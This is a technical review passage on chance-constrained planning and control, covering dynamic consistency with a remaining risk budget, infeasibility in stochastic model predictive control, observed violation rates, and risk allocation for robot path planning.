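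Linearity matters because expected utility weights every outcome by its probability, so doubling the chance of a shortage doubles its contribution. A chance constraint applies no penalty to risk up to 10% and rules out anything above that. In the stock problem, a shortage penalty of 90 has the same effect for every probability q of a surge, because the nine extra units are worth buying when 90q exceeds 9, that is, when q exceeds 10%. But if a surge meant a demand of 20, the penalty would have to be 190, so no single penalty reproduces the constraint in every problem. LaValle's main point, that Blau's example survives, therefore seems right to the extent that "utility" means ordinary expected utility with a fixed penalty for failure, regardless of who was right about the technical claim.

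Chance constraints remained in use despite these results. *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) reviews a large body of later work, most of it on solving such problems when the distribution is only partly known.

### Why later decisions depart from the plan

The stock planner received new information only once, but a planner that controls a system over many steps receives it at every step. The two readings then make its later decisions depart from its original plan.

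Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, call a sequence of problems dynamically consistent if the strategy that was optimal at the start is still optimal when the decision maker solves the problem again later. A planner that only minimizes expected cost has this property, provided the disturbances are independent and its strategy assigns an action to each state it might observe. The best action in a state depends on the costs that can still follow, not on how likely the system was to reach that state, so solving again gives the same answer.

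Now add the requirement that the final state be acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the best plan uses the whole risk budget. Let μ(x) be the probability that the system is in state x halfway through, and r(x) the probability that the plan will eventually fail from there. Then

Σ μ(x)·r(x) = δ

The budget is an average over the states the system might have reached. Unless r(x) is the same in all of them, it is above δ in some and below δ in others. If the system reaches a state where r(x) is above δ, a planner that solves the problem again with the same δ has to reject the rest of its plan and become more cautious. It may find that no admissible plan exists, which is a practical problem for feedback controllers. If r(x) is below δ, the planner has unused budget and will take more risk wherever that saves money. Either way it abandons the plan, although nothing unforeseen has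 happened. The stock problem is the extreme case, in which r is 1 after news of a surge and 0 otherwise.

Carpentier and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the choice of state variable. The original constraint applies to the whole distribution of states, but a planner that has observed the system knows its current state. They also call it a naive modelling choice to keep the same limit in every later problem, since the decision maker's view of the constraint may change over time. Their first remedy is to let the action depend on the probability distribution as well as the observed state. This restores consistency in principle, but a distribution over a continuous state is infinite-dimensional, and they concede that nobody could solve the resulting equation in practice.

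The same argument applies to a joint chance constraint, which covers all time steps together, once the planner adds a yes-or-no variable that records whether every condition has held so far. A requirement about the whole journey then becomes a requirement about that variable's final value.

### The remaining risk budget as a state variable

A much smaller addition is enough. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, add a single number z to the state for each constraint. For a chance constraint, z is the remaining risk budget, and it starts at δ. After each random disturbance w, the planner changes z by an amount v(w), which can be positive for some disturbances and negative for others but has to average zero. At the end, z must be at least 1 if the system has failed and at least 0 if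 it hasn't. The lowest expected cost from state s at step k then satisfies

Vₖ(s, z) = min E[cost + Vₖ₊₁(s′, z + v(w))], subject to E[v(w)] = 0

where s′ is the next state and the minimum is over both the action and the budget changes v.

This problem allows the same plans as the original. Since the changes average zero, the expected final budget is still δ. The final budget must be at least 1 if the plan fails and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of failure can't exceed δ. Conversely, take any plan that uses its whole budget, and let z be its current probability of failure. This probability changes as new information arrives, but its expected change is always zero, and it ends at 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds. (If the plan leaves some budget unused, z also includes the surplus.) With z in the state, the planner can work backwards from the last step as usual, and solving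 again at (s, z) returns the same plan. Carpentier and colleagues prove this for independent disturbances with finitely many possible values.

In the stock problem, z starts at 0.10. If demand is 10, z rises to 1. If demand is 1, z falls to about 0.053, since 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. A planner that replans after a surge, with a budget of 1, still orders nothing. The extra state variable keeps the planner to the whole-policy reading, including the part that looked objectionable.

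Carpentier and colleagues tried both approaches on a simulated dam that sells electricity over 12 periods. The dam starts with 10 units of water, can hold 20, and must finish with at least 10 with probability 90%. One method replaces the constraint with a fixed reward for finishing above the target. The reward settled at 62.4 after about ten rounds of adjustment. In 10,000 simulated runs, the dam then earned 188.9 on average and met the target 90.3% of the time. In some dry runs, the planner released as much water as it could sell and let the dam drain, even though this meant missing the target. The other method, which uses a remaining risk budget, produced nearly the same behaviour, with average earnings of 187.5 and a success rate of 89.6%. Carpentier and colleagues attributed the small differences to numerical resolution.

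They then started the dam at the fourth period with only 5 units of water. The fixed-reward strategy met the target in 83.3% of runs and earned 92.0. The other strategy, given a new risk budget of 10%, met it in 90.2% and earned 87.7. The original plan had accepted a risk of nearly 17% from that position, so this is a case where r(x) is above δ. A planner that had carried its budget from the beginning would arrive with about 17% left and continue as planned. If its operator wants a 90% chance of meeting the target from here on, the planner sets z to 10% and looks up the more cautious action, without solving the problem again. The fixed-reward strategy can't be adjusted this way, because the right reward depends on the starting level and the limit.

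Adding a budget to the state increases computation. The dam's volume takes 201 possible values in steps of 0.1, so the fixed-reward method works with 201 states per period. A budget with 100 levels (an illustrative number) would raise this to about 20,000. In each state, the planner must also choose a budget change for each of 21 possible inflows, with the changes averaging zero. A second chance constraint with its own budget would raise the count to about two million. That is manageable for a dam, but a robot arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹² states even without a budget.

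### What carries over to other cutoffs

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates the independence axiom will face some choices in which they prefer to refuse free information. The axiom requires that a preference for one gamble over another survive when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. As Kosonen points out, ignoring small probabilities violates the axiom, because mixing can lower a prize's probability below the threshold. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome violates it for the same reason. The argument does not cover forward pruning in chess, where the small probability concerns the program's own judgement of a move.

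Suppose a homeowner ignores probabilities below 1%. Eight per cent of houses have faulty wiring and a 10% chance of a fire that would cost 1,000, and the others never burn. Insurance costs 20. The overall chance of a fire is 0.8%, so the owner ignores it and doesn't insure. A free inspection would have an 8% chance of finding a fault, in which case the risk of fire would be 10% and the owner would insure. Before the inspection, the owner sees only an 8% chance of spending 20 and no benefit, because the 0.8% chance of fire is ignored. The owner would therefore pay up to 1.6 to avoid the inspection, even though it would reduce expected costs by 6.4.

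Blau's result about perfect information is more specific to chance constraints. If the inspector could predict the fire itself, the owner would pay the premium only 0.8% of the time, again below the threshold, so the information would be worth zero. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) proves that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. That theorem doesn't cover naive discounting in general, because naive discounting violates dominance in other cases. But the −0.45 in the stock problem comes instead from a constraint that forbids the old decision once the facts are known.

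Carpentier and colleagues prove their results on inconsistency over time for any limit on an expected quantity, such as average water use, so replacing the chance constraint with a limit on expected damage would leave the problem in place. A fixed penalty for failure avoids the problem but gives up the 90% guarantee. Naive discounting becomes inconsistent for a different reason, the threshold crossings that the money pump exploits.

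Such an agent has no total budget to carry forward. The nearest equivalent is to keep judging every outcome by its initial probability. This is a form of what philosophers call resolute choice, which Kosonen examines as a defence against the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* contends that the problems with this defence become apparent once someone spells it out. The homeowner would read the inspector's report, learn that the house has a 10% chance of burning down, and decline the insurance because the figure was 0.8% yesterday.

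## Controllers operating near their probability limit

Controllers for robots and heating systems usually reapply their chance constraint to each state they measure, often many times a second. The standard method is stochastic model predictive control (stochastic MPC). The controller plans a few steps ahead, allowing for random disturbances, then carries out only the first step and plans again.

### One cycle, step by step

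Suppose the delivery robot drives along a wall and its wheels slip sideways by a random amount at each step. Its distance from the wall follows

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + uₖ + wₖ

where s is the distance in centimetres, u is a sideways move of at most 15 cm in either direction, and w is the slip, which is Gaussian with mean zero and σ = 10 cm. The robot may touch the wall with a probability of at most 1% at each step. To keep its path short, the controller minimizes the expected distance. It looks three steps ahead.

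1. The controller measures the distance, say 30 cm.
2. It predicts the next three distances for any choice of moves. The slips add up, so the standard deviation of the prediction grows from 10 cm after one step to 14.1 cm after two and 17.3 cm after three.
3. It multiplies each standard deviation by 2.33 to turn the chance constraint into a margin. The expected distance must be at least 23.3 cm, then 32.9 cm, then 40.3 cm.
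4. It finds the best moves within these margins, which are 6.7 cm towards the wall, then 9.6 cm and 7.4 cm away from it.
5. It makes only the first move.
6. It measures again. If the robot slipped 4 cm away from the wall, the distance is now 27.3 cm, and the new plan begins with a move of 4 cm towards the wall.

The robot never carries out the planned retreat to 40.3 cm. Each measurement removes the uncertainty built up in the prediction, so the controller keeps aiming for 23.3 cm and operates at its 1% probability limit at nearly every step.

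### When the next problem has no solution

Now suppose a large slip leaves the robot 5 cm from the wall. It hasn't touched anything, but the margin requires 23.3 cm, and its longest move, 15 cm, would take it only to 20 cm. The optimizer reports that the problem has no solution instead of returning the 15 cm move as the best available, so the controller has no action to apply.

This happens whenever the robot is less than 8.3 cm from the wall. A controller that aims for 23.3 cm ends up that close if the robot slips more than 15 cm towards the wall, which has a probability of 6.7%. The optimization therefore fails about once in fifteen steps, nearly seven times as often as the robot touches the wall.

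A controller has recursive feasibility if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. *Probabilistically Input-to-State Stable Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2024) points out that a controller that always plans from the measured state cannot have a strict guarantee under unbounded disturbances, because a large enough disturbance can push the system out of the region where solutions exist. In the driving simulations in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024), some runs stop partway because the controller has no feasible plan left, while the runs with a stricter condition on the end of each plan continue.

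The best evidence that this causes harm comes from a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) tested a chance-constrained controller in a corridor with 12 people, allowing a collision risk of 10%, 1% or 0.1% for each person at each time step. In 200 runs at each setting, it collided 9%, 8% and 10% of the time. Cutting the permitted risk a hundredfold made the robot slower but had no visible effect on collisions. According to the paper, this controller often collides once its problem becomes infeasible, because it can't recover. Wrong predictions of how people would walk probably contributed too, since they caused most of the collisions in a related test without chance constraints. A version that planned several routes in parallel, and so was more likely to find a solution, collided in 4%, 7% and 3% of runs.

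The same paper also reports a test in which a real robot moved among five walking people for five minutes per controller. People had to take evasive action in 4 of 61 encounters with the single-route controller and in none of 60 with the parallel version. This difference could be due to chance, but the experimenters also saw that people had to step aside when the single-route controllers became infeasible. Infeasibility is the only kind of instability near the limit with direct evidence from hardware.

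### Remedies for infeasibility

The simplest remedy is a soft constraint, which lets the optimizer break the limit but adds a penalty for doing so. At 5 cm from the wall, the robot would then make its full 15 cm move, with a 2.3% risk. If the penalty for a missing centimetre of margin is smaller than the benefit of the centimetre of path it saves, the optimizer will break the limit even when it could meet it. Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, note that soft constraints often lose the guarantee that the running system will satisfy the original chance constraint, and that the same is true of recovery mechanisms, which take over when the main problem has no solution.

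One such mechanism is a backup controller. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes an automated car with a second MPC that runs continuously on its own computer, using a different solver and a more detailed tyre model. The car normally discards the backup's plans. If the main controller can't find a feasible plan, the backup takes over and prioritises safety over passenger comfort. It hands control back once the main controller has an optimal solution again and switching is safe. The main controller's chance constraint doesn't apply while the backup is in control. For the delivery robot, the backup would take over about once in fifteen steps, so the robot's safety would depend heavily on it.

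Another option is to start the optimization from the predicted state when the measured one has no solution. The robot is 5 cm from the wall, but the controller plans as if it were at the expected 23.3 cm, so it can continue with the old plan and move 9.6 cm. In this simple version, the robot's expected distance from the wall is then 14.6 cm, with a 7.2% risk of touching it. A full 15 cm move would have cut the risk to 2.3%. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) criticizes this approach for deliberately neglecting the latest measurement. The approach also weakens the guarantee. In *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026), the chance constraint holds given the most recent measured state from which the problem was feasible, which may be several steps old.

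If the disturbances are bounded, a constraint on the first step can let the controller keep planning from the measured state. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) shows that tightened margins alone do not guarantee recursive feasibility, and also requires the first move to leave the system in a state from which a solution exists, whatever the next disturbance. Preparing for the worst case sacrifices some performance, and sometimes no such move exists. If the robot could slip up to 25 cm at a time, repeated worst-case slips would bring it 10 cm closer to the wall at every step even with the largest possible correction, so no starting distance would be safe.

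Indirect feedback avoids the problem by applying the constraints only to a nominal path, the path the system would follow without disturbances. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) introduced this method. The controller starts each optimization from the next state in the previous nominal plan, so disturbances can't make the constraints unsatisfiable. Measurements affect the objective, and a fixed correction pulls the real system towards the nominal path.

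Suppose the correction removes half of the robot's deviation at each step. The standard deviation then settles at 11.5 cm, and a nominal path 26.9 cm from the wall keeps the long-run risk at 1% per step. But if the robot is 5 cm from the wall, the correction moves it only 10.9 cm away, which leaves a 5.6% risk at the next step. The constraint is still satisfied because it averages over all the slips that might have happened since the start. This is the whole-policy reading from the stock problem, and it has the same weakness. The correction would also exceed the robot's 15 cm limit in about 1% of steps, so a hard limit on moves becomes a probabilistic one.

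In *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023) distinguish these methods by which state the probability is conditioned on. Indirect feedback uses the initial state. Their alternative, robust-stochastic MPC, uses the state one step earlier and guarantees later feasibility by planning for the worst case of every disturbance after the first. They also propose a compromise that resets the nominal path to the measured state every M steps.

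Bartos and colleagues take a different approach, called reconditioning. Their controller starts from the measured state but updates the required probabilities based on all the disturbances so far. After unfavorable disturbances, it relaxes the constraint enough for a solution to exist, while keeping the violation probability, as judged from the start, within the limit. This serves much the same purpose as carrying a remaining risk budget in the state. The proof covers linear systems with Gaussian disturbances, and the method can't enforce hard limits on the controller's commands.

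### Observed violation rates

Recursive feasibility only means that the controller always has a plan. Researchers estimate how often the running system breaks its limit by simulating it many times and counting the violations.

| Study and method | Permitted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Köhler and colleagues, near a steady state: indirect feedback | 30% | 27.08% |
| Same task: robust-stochastic MPC | 30% | 0.00% |
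| Köhler and colleagues, pushing against the limit: indirect feedback | 10% | 9.485% |
| Same task: robust-stochastic MPC | 10% | 0.005% |
| Bartos and colleagues: reconditioning, two versions | 30% | 30.6% and 30.3% |
| Same task: soft constraints | 30% | 8.8% |
| Same task: indirect feedback with optimized corrections | 30% | 100% |

Köhler and colleagues simulated a chain of four linked quantities in which a disturbance takes several steps to have much effect on the constrained quantity. They ran each controller 1,000 times for 300 steps and counted violations after step 50. In the task near a steady state, robust-stochastic MPC enforced the 30% probability limit almost as if it banned violations entirely, because the method assumes the worst case for later disturbances, which accounted for nearly all the risk. Its average cost was 20% higher than that of indirect feedback.

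A violation rate close to the permitted one does not show that a controller is efficient. In the other task, the controller had to keep the constrained quantity as high as possible without exceeding the limit. Robust-stochastic MPC averaged 0.0006 below the limit and almost never crossed it. Indirect feedback averaged 0.0171 below and crossed it in 9.5% of cases. It performed worse and had far more violations because its constraints ignored the latest measurement.

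The building test by Bartos and colleagues required a room to stay above 21°C with a probability of at least 70% at every step, while the controller aimed to minimize heating costs. They ran 5,000 simulations of ten steps each and recorded the violation rate at the worst step. With reconditioning, this rate was 30.6% in one version and 30.3% in the other. The sampling error is about 0.65 points, so both results are consistent with the proven limit of 30%. The soft-constrained controller stayed well below that limit without such a proof, but its average cost was slightly higher than with either version of reconditioning.

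The 100% in the last row is a clear case of an optimizer making its own safety limit ineffective. The proof for indirect feedback assumes that the corrections are fixed in advance, so that the optimizer can't influence how far the real system strays from the nominal path. When Bartos and colleagues let the optimizer choose the corrections as well, every run violated the limit at the worst step. The controller also had by far the lowest heating cost, which they dismiss as meaningless. The violations occurred even though the simulated disturbances had exactly the Gaussian distribution that the model assumed.

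Observed violation rates can also be low because the system's task rarely requires it to approach its limits. In *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) simulated balancing an inverted pendulum, allowing a 10% chance of any violation during a 100-step run. The controller did not know the disturbance distribution, so it used 750 sample disturbance sequences to build a region that should contain at least 90% of future error sequences. It then kept the nominal path far enough from the limits to leave room for that region. In 1,000 test runs, the region contained 92.3% of error sequences, close to the intended 90%, but 99% of runs stayed within the limits. Most of this difference arose because the pendulum's target was well inside the limits, so many errors that left the region did not cause a violation.

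Researchers are extending the guarantees to other risk measures. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for an indirect-feedback controller with these constraints. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses CVaR constraints and a harder test, in which a simulated quadrotor flies into the corner between a wall and the floor while wind pushes it towards both.

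Hardware results are much less informative about violation rates. In *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026), a small drone with a permitted failure probability of 10% stayed inside its computed safety region on every flight. The paper concludes from this that the drone met its chance constraint, but supporting that conclusion with 95% confidence would take about 30 independent flights without a failure. The drone also followed an optimized trajectory rather than running stochastic MPC. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) reports no collisions between a real robot and the people walking around it. The planner estimated a collision probability that averaged 2.3% and peaked at 5.4%, but a short trial without collisions can't confirm those estimates.

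### Jumps at the limit

A controller that has to choose between separate plans can also be unstable, even when every problem it faces has a solution. If the available plans form a continuous range, small changes near a limit are usually harmless. For example, if the delivery robot's risk budget rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, its margin shrinks by less than a millimetre.

Suppose the robot can take a corridor in 40 seconds or a nearly riskless detour in 70. It takes the corridor if the estimated collision risk there is 0.99% and the detour if the estimate is 1.01%. That difference amounts to two collisions in 10,000 trips, but it makes the journey 75% longer. If a collision were as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, the extra 0.02 percentage points of risk would be equivalent to only 0.2 seconds, so a planner that weighed collisions against delay would rate the corridor almost the same at either estimate.

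Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues built a system to correct for excessive caution in robot planning (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, 2023). A planner with a nominal limit of 5% produced plans whose highest estimated risk was only 0.94%. Their system continually chooses among plans from three planners, which run in parallel with nominal limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. It estimates the risk of each plan separately and carries out the least conservative one whose estimate is below 5%. If none qualifies, the robot brakes.

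In 100 simulated runs with six pedestrians, the highest estimated risk was 4.54%, so the system came much closer to its limit without exceeding it. Average travel time fell from 18.2 seconds with the 5% planner to 16.1 seconds, and the robot temporarily froze in 5% of runs, down from 16%. In a harder test with ten pedestrians who sometimes changed direction, it collided in 2% of runs, compared with 1% for the 5% planner and 8% for the 20% planner. Switching at a cutoff therefore saved time without obvious harm.

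However, Mustafa and colleagues report how much the system used each planner, but not how often it switched between them. In their one trial with a real robot, it used the 20% planner 94% of the time and the 10% planner the other 6%, which could mean a single switch and return or several. The jumps in the constructed corridor example follow from the rule, but the study doesn't measure how often real controllers jump because an estimate has barely crossed δ.

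### Switching back and forth

Noise in the risk estimate can make a controller switch routes repeatedly even when conditions haven't changed. Suppose the corridor's true risk is 0.9%, and the controller estimates it at each cycle by simulating 1,000 random outcomes and counting collisions. The true risk is within the 1% limit, but the estimate will exceed that limit in about 29% of cycles. If each cycle uses new samples, the controller will switch routes between consecutive cycles about 41% of the time, or roughly four times a second at ten cycles per second.

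With 100,000 samples, the estimate would exceed 1% in fewer than one cycle in a thousand. But a robot may not have time to draw that many, and more samples don't reduce noise in the measured positions of people and obstacles.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting different thresholds for leaving a plan and returning to it. The robot might abandon the corridor when the estimated risk exceeds 1% and reconsider it only when the estimate falls below 0.5%. In the example with 1,000 samples, the route would then change in about 9% of cycles instead of 41%. The robot would be less efficient, however, because it would choose the detour 84% of the time instead of 29%, even though the corridor is within the limit throughout. Setting one threshold above 1% and the other below it would reduce the delay, but the robot would sometimes keep to a plan whose estimated risk is above its limit.

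*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* describes a related kind of switching, caused by nearly equal costs rather than by an estimated risk crossing δ. Its robot repeatedly chooses which way to pass each pedestrian. According to the paper, frequent changes can lead to collisions even if every choice has the lowest cost at the time. The planner discounts the cost of the previous choice by 25%, so an alternative replaces it only if its cost is at least that much lower. In simulations without the discount, the robot kept switching and its optimization failed more often. In simulations where it had to keep its previous choice for as long as that choice was available, it took longer to reach its goal.

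Event-triggered replanning keeps the current plan until some condition shows that it is no longer good enough. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, use a computed bound on the plan's total risk as the trigger. They also set a minimum time between replans, which prevents very rapid switching. The robot may therefore have to keep following a plan that exceeds its risk budget until that time has passed, protected only by a filter that checks its next command.

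The replanning triggers were compared in 100 simulated trials per method, in a corridor with 12 moving obstacles where prediction errors grew partway along. Collisions occurred in 2% of trials with risk-triggered replanning and 9% with replanning at regular intervals. The two methods replanned almost equally often, 39.1 and 38.5 times per trial, so the benefit came from better timing. In a denser crowd with steadier errors, replanning reduced collisions only slightly, from 4% of trials with the filter alone to 3%, because the alternative plans were about equally risky.

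Suganda and Hu also ran ten trials per method on a real robot with virtual obstacles. The robot reached its goal without a collision in nine trials with the risk trigger and six with the filter alone. They acknowledge that their risk bound applies to the plan under evaluation, not to the system's behaviour as it keeps replanning. These comparisons support using a risk threshold to decide when to replan, but none varies the minimum time between replans, so they don't show how much rapid switching that minimum prevents.

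## Simulation tests of risk-bounded robot planning

Most of the controllers above apply their risk limit separately at each step, which only loosely limits the risk of a whole trip. If a robot has a 1% risk of collision at each of 100 independent steps, its chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Limits on collision risk at each time step are still common. The controller in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any obstacle at each step. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, likewise require a robot to be clear of obstacles with a set probability at each step. Such limits may suit a controller that looks a few seconds ahead and has no fixed end to its task. But someone sending a robot across a building wants to know whether it will arrive without hitting anything,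 which requires a joint chance constraint with one risk budget δ for the whole path.

### Adding up risk along a path

Checking a joint constraint exactly is usually intractable, so many planners rely on the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_N) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_N)

Here Aᵢ is a collision at step i. If the risks of the separate steps add up to no more than δ, the risk of at least one collision can't exceed δ. The inequality holds whether or not the collisions are independent, so the planner doesn't need a model of how they are related.

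However, the sum of the per-step risks can be far higher than the true risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) shows that the sum is exact if collisions at different steps never occur together. If a collision at one step always comes with a collision at every other, splitting the risk budget δ equally over N steps leaves a true risk of only δ/N, because the sum counts the same event N times. If collisions at different steps are independent, the sum is only slightly too high, and risks that add up to 1% give a true risk of at least 0.995%. Ono and colleagues expect the sum to be close to the true risk in most practical problems too, because hitting an obstacle at one time step doesn't usually imply hitting it at another. Later tests show that this depends on the length of the time step.

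### Splitting the budget

The simplest way to use the union bound is to give every step an equal share of the budget, but this wastes most of it on steps that carry hardly any risk. Suppose the delivery robot's trip has ten steps and a total budget of 1%, and its position error at each step is Gaussian with σ = 10 cm. Eight of the steps cross open floor, 50 cm from the nearest obstacle. On one of the other two steps, the robot rounds a corner, where each centimetre of clearance adds 2 cm to the path. On the other, it passes a box, where each centimetre adds only 0.2 cm.

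1. With an equal split, each step gets 0.1%, which requires a margin of 30.9 cm. The corner and the box together add 68.0 cm to the path.
2. The open-floor steps each carry a risk of about 3 in 10 million, so almost all of their combined 0.8% is unused. If the planner gives it to the corner and the box, they have 0.5% each. Their margins shrink to 25.8 cm, and the added distance falls to 56.7 cm.
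3. Clearance costs more at the corner, so the planner moves budget there from the box. With 0.9% for the corner and 0.1% for the box, the margins are 23.7 cm and 30.9 cm, and the added distance is 53.5 cm. The best possible split would save less than another millimetre.

The path is now 14.5 cm shorter, but the robot's actual risk has risen from about 0.2% to about 1%, because the equal split had left four fifths of the allowed risk unused.

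Ono and Williams introduced this idea, risk allocation, in 2008. Their iterative version works much like the second step of the example. It plans a path with the risk budget split equally among the steps, moves unused budget to the steps at their limit, and plans again. The old path still satisfies the new limits, so the new path is at least as good by the planner's objective.

Blackmore and Ono later chose the path and the split together, which also covers the third step. For a straight boundary, each step's constraint becomes

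h·x̄ᵢ ≤ g − σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δᵢ), with δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ δ

where x̄ᵢ is the planned position, h and g describe the boundary, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the position error towards it. The margin σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δᵢ) is a convex function of δᵢ as long as δᵢ is at most 50%. If the cost is also convex, an optimizer can find the best path and split for a robot that has to stay inside a convex region, such as an empty rectangular room.

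An obstacle in the middle of the room makes planning harder because the robot must pass to one side of it or the other. The planner represents each such choice with a yes-or-no variable, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. It searches the combinations by branch and bound, discarding a group of combinations once it has proved that none can beat the best plan found so far. In tests by Ono and colleagues, computation time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

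### Allocation methods compared

The same paper compares four ways of enforcing a 1% limit on the probability of failure. A simulated vehicle had to cross a unit square in ten steps, around a box the researchers placed at random in each of 100 runs. They estimated each plan's true failure probability from a million simulated trips, drawing errors from the distribution the planner assumed. The paper's "cost" measures control effort.

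| Method | True probability of failure | Cost | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized split, allowing for feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Optimized split, no feedback | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25.0 s |
| Equal split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

The optimized split with feedback had an 8% lower cost than the equal split but 44 times the risk. Both stayed within the risk budget, so the optimized plan is better by the planner's standard.

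The sampling method's plans failed twelve times as often as the limit allowed. The method draws 100 possible sequences of disturbances and looks for the best plan that fails in no more than 1% of them. The optimizer can fit its path to those samples, and the plan then fails much more often on new ones. This is another case of an optimizer exploiting an error in a risk estimate, even though the samples came from the correct distribution. More samples would help, but planning with 300 took over an hour and 1,000 exceeded the computer's memory.

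On a simplified version of the task, Ono and colleagues also tried a planner with a fixed penalty for failure and no constraint. With a penalty of 10, its failure probability ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on where the box was, because in some positions driving through the box added less to the total the planner minimized than going around it. With a penalty of 100, the range was 0.9% to about 12%. This fits the earlier argument from the stock problem that no single penalty reproduces a chance constraint in every situation.

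### Tree search with a risk limit

Mixed-integer planners need an explicit description of the obstacles in terms of the robot's coordinates, which is often unavailable for an arm with several joints. A rapidly exploring random tree needs only a way to test whether a position hits an obstacle. It repeatedly picks a random point, extends the nearest branch of a growing tree of paths towards it, and keeps the new piece if it is clear of obstacles. The chance-constrained version that Luders, Kothari and How published in 2010 also predicts how the position error develops along each branch, and keeps a piece only if a bound on its collision risk is within the limit.

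Later papers describe that limit differently. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, say the method applies the union bound to a whole path. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, list it among methods that limit the risk at each moment independently. The second description is probably right for the original version, because How helped develop the method and co-wrote the 2020 paper.

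All of these methods fix a path in advance. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, instead plan for what the robot might observe along the way. Their algorithm, RAO*, searches over beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the robot might be in. It limits the execution risk, the probability of breaking a constraint at any point from now on. For a belief b, this is

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σ P(o) · er(b_o)

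where r(b) is the probability that the robot is already breaking the constraint. The sum covers each observation o the robot might make next if it has been safe so far, and b_o is its belief after making it. The formula avoids the double counting of the union bound, because the second term follows only the cases that have survived.

The full tree of actions and observations is usually too large to build, so RAO* estimates the risk of unexplored branches and prunes any branch whose estimate exceeds the limit. Because the estimate is never above the true risk, this never discards an acceptable plan, whereas pruning based on the union bound can. But *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that a branch that survives may still be too risky.

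A robot that has to act before the RAO* search is complete may exceed its risk limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) constructs an example with a risk limit of 2/3. If RAO* stops early, it counts an unexplored state as riskless and selects an action with an estimated risk of 1/4 but a true risk of 3/4.

Papers also disagree about whether RAO*'s completed plans are optimal. Santana and colleagues describe them as optimal among deterministic policies, and *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) also calls them optimal. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) says that RAO* doesn't always find the optimum and provides no bound on how far short it falls.

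### Why finer time steps can make estimates worse

Suppose the delivery robot stops for ten seconds at an estimated 23.3 cm from a wall. Its position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so there is a 1% chance that it is touching the wall, and this chance doesn't change while it stands still. A planner that checks once a second and adds up the risks estimates a 10% chance of contact during the stop. One that checks ten times a second estimates 100%. If the second planner treats the checks as independent and multiplies the chances of passing each, it estimates 63%.

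Janson and colleagues prove that when errors are Gaussian, adding points to any path makes the summed estimate of its collision risk grow without limit and the multiplied estimate approach 100%. Each point on a given path has a collision risk of at least some ε above zero, so for k points the summed estimate is at least kε and the multiplied estimate is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With enough points, a planner that uses either estimate will reject every path, including very safe ones.

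Coarse time steps cause the opposite error, because the robot can hit something between two checks. In one simulation by Ono and colleagues, a planned path appears to cut across an obstacle. They attribute this to the constraint, which applies only to positions at the time steps. The failure rates they report for those plans presumably leave out such collisions too.

To measure the errors in several risk estimates, Janson and colleagues planned paths with a target risk of 1% and compared the estimates with the true risk under their model. They found the true risk by Monte Carlo simulation, simulating the trip many times with random errors and counting collisions. Plain simulation would need about 38,000 trips to estimate a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. Two techniques let them plan a path with a few thousand simulated trips in total. One was to steer the simulated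 robot towards obstacles and reweight the results to correct for it.

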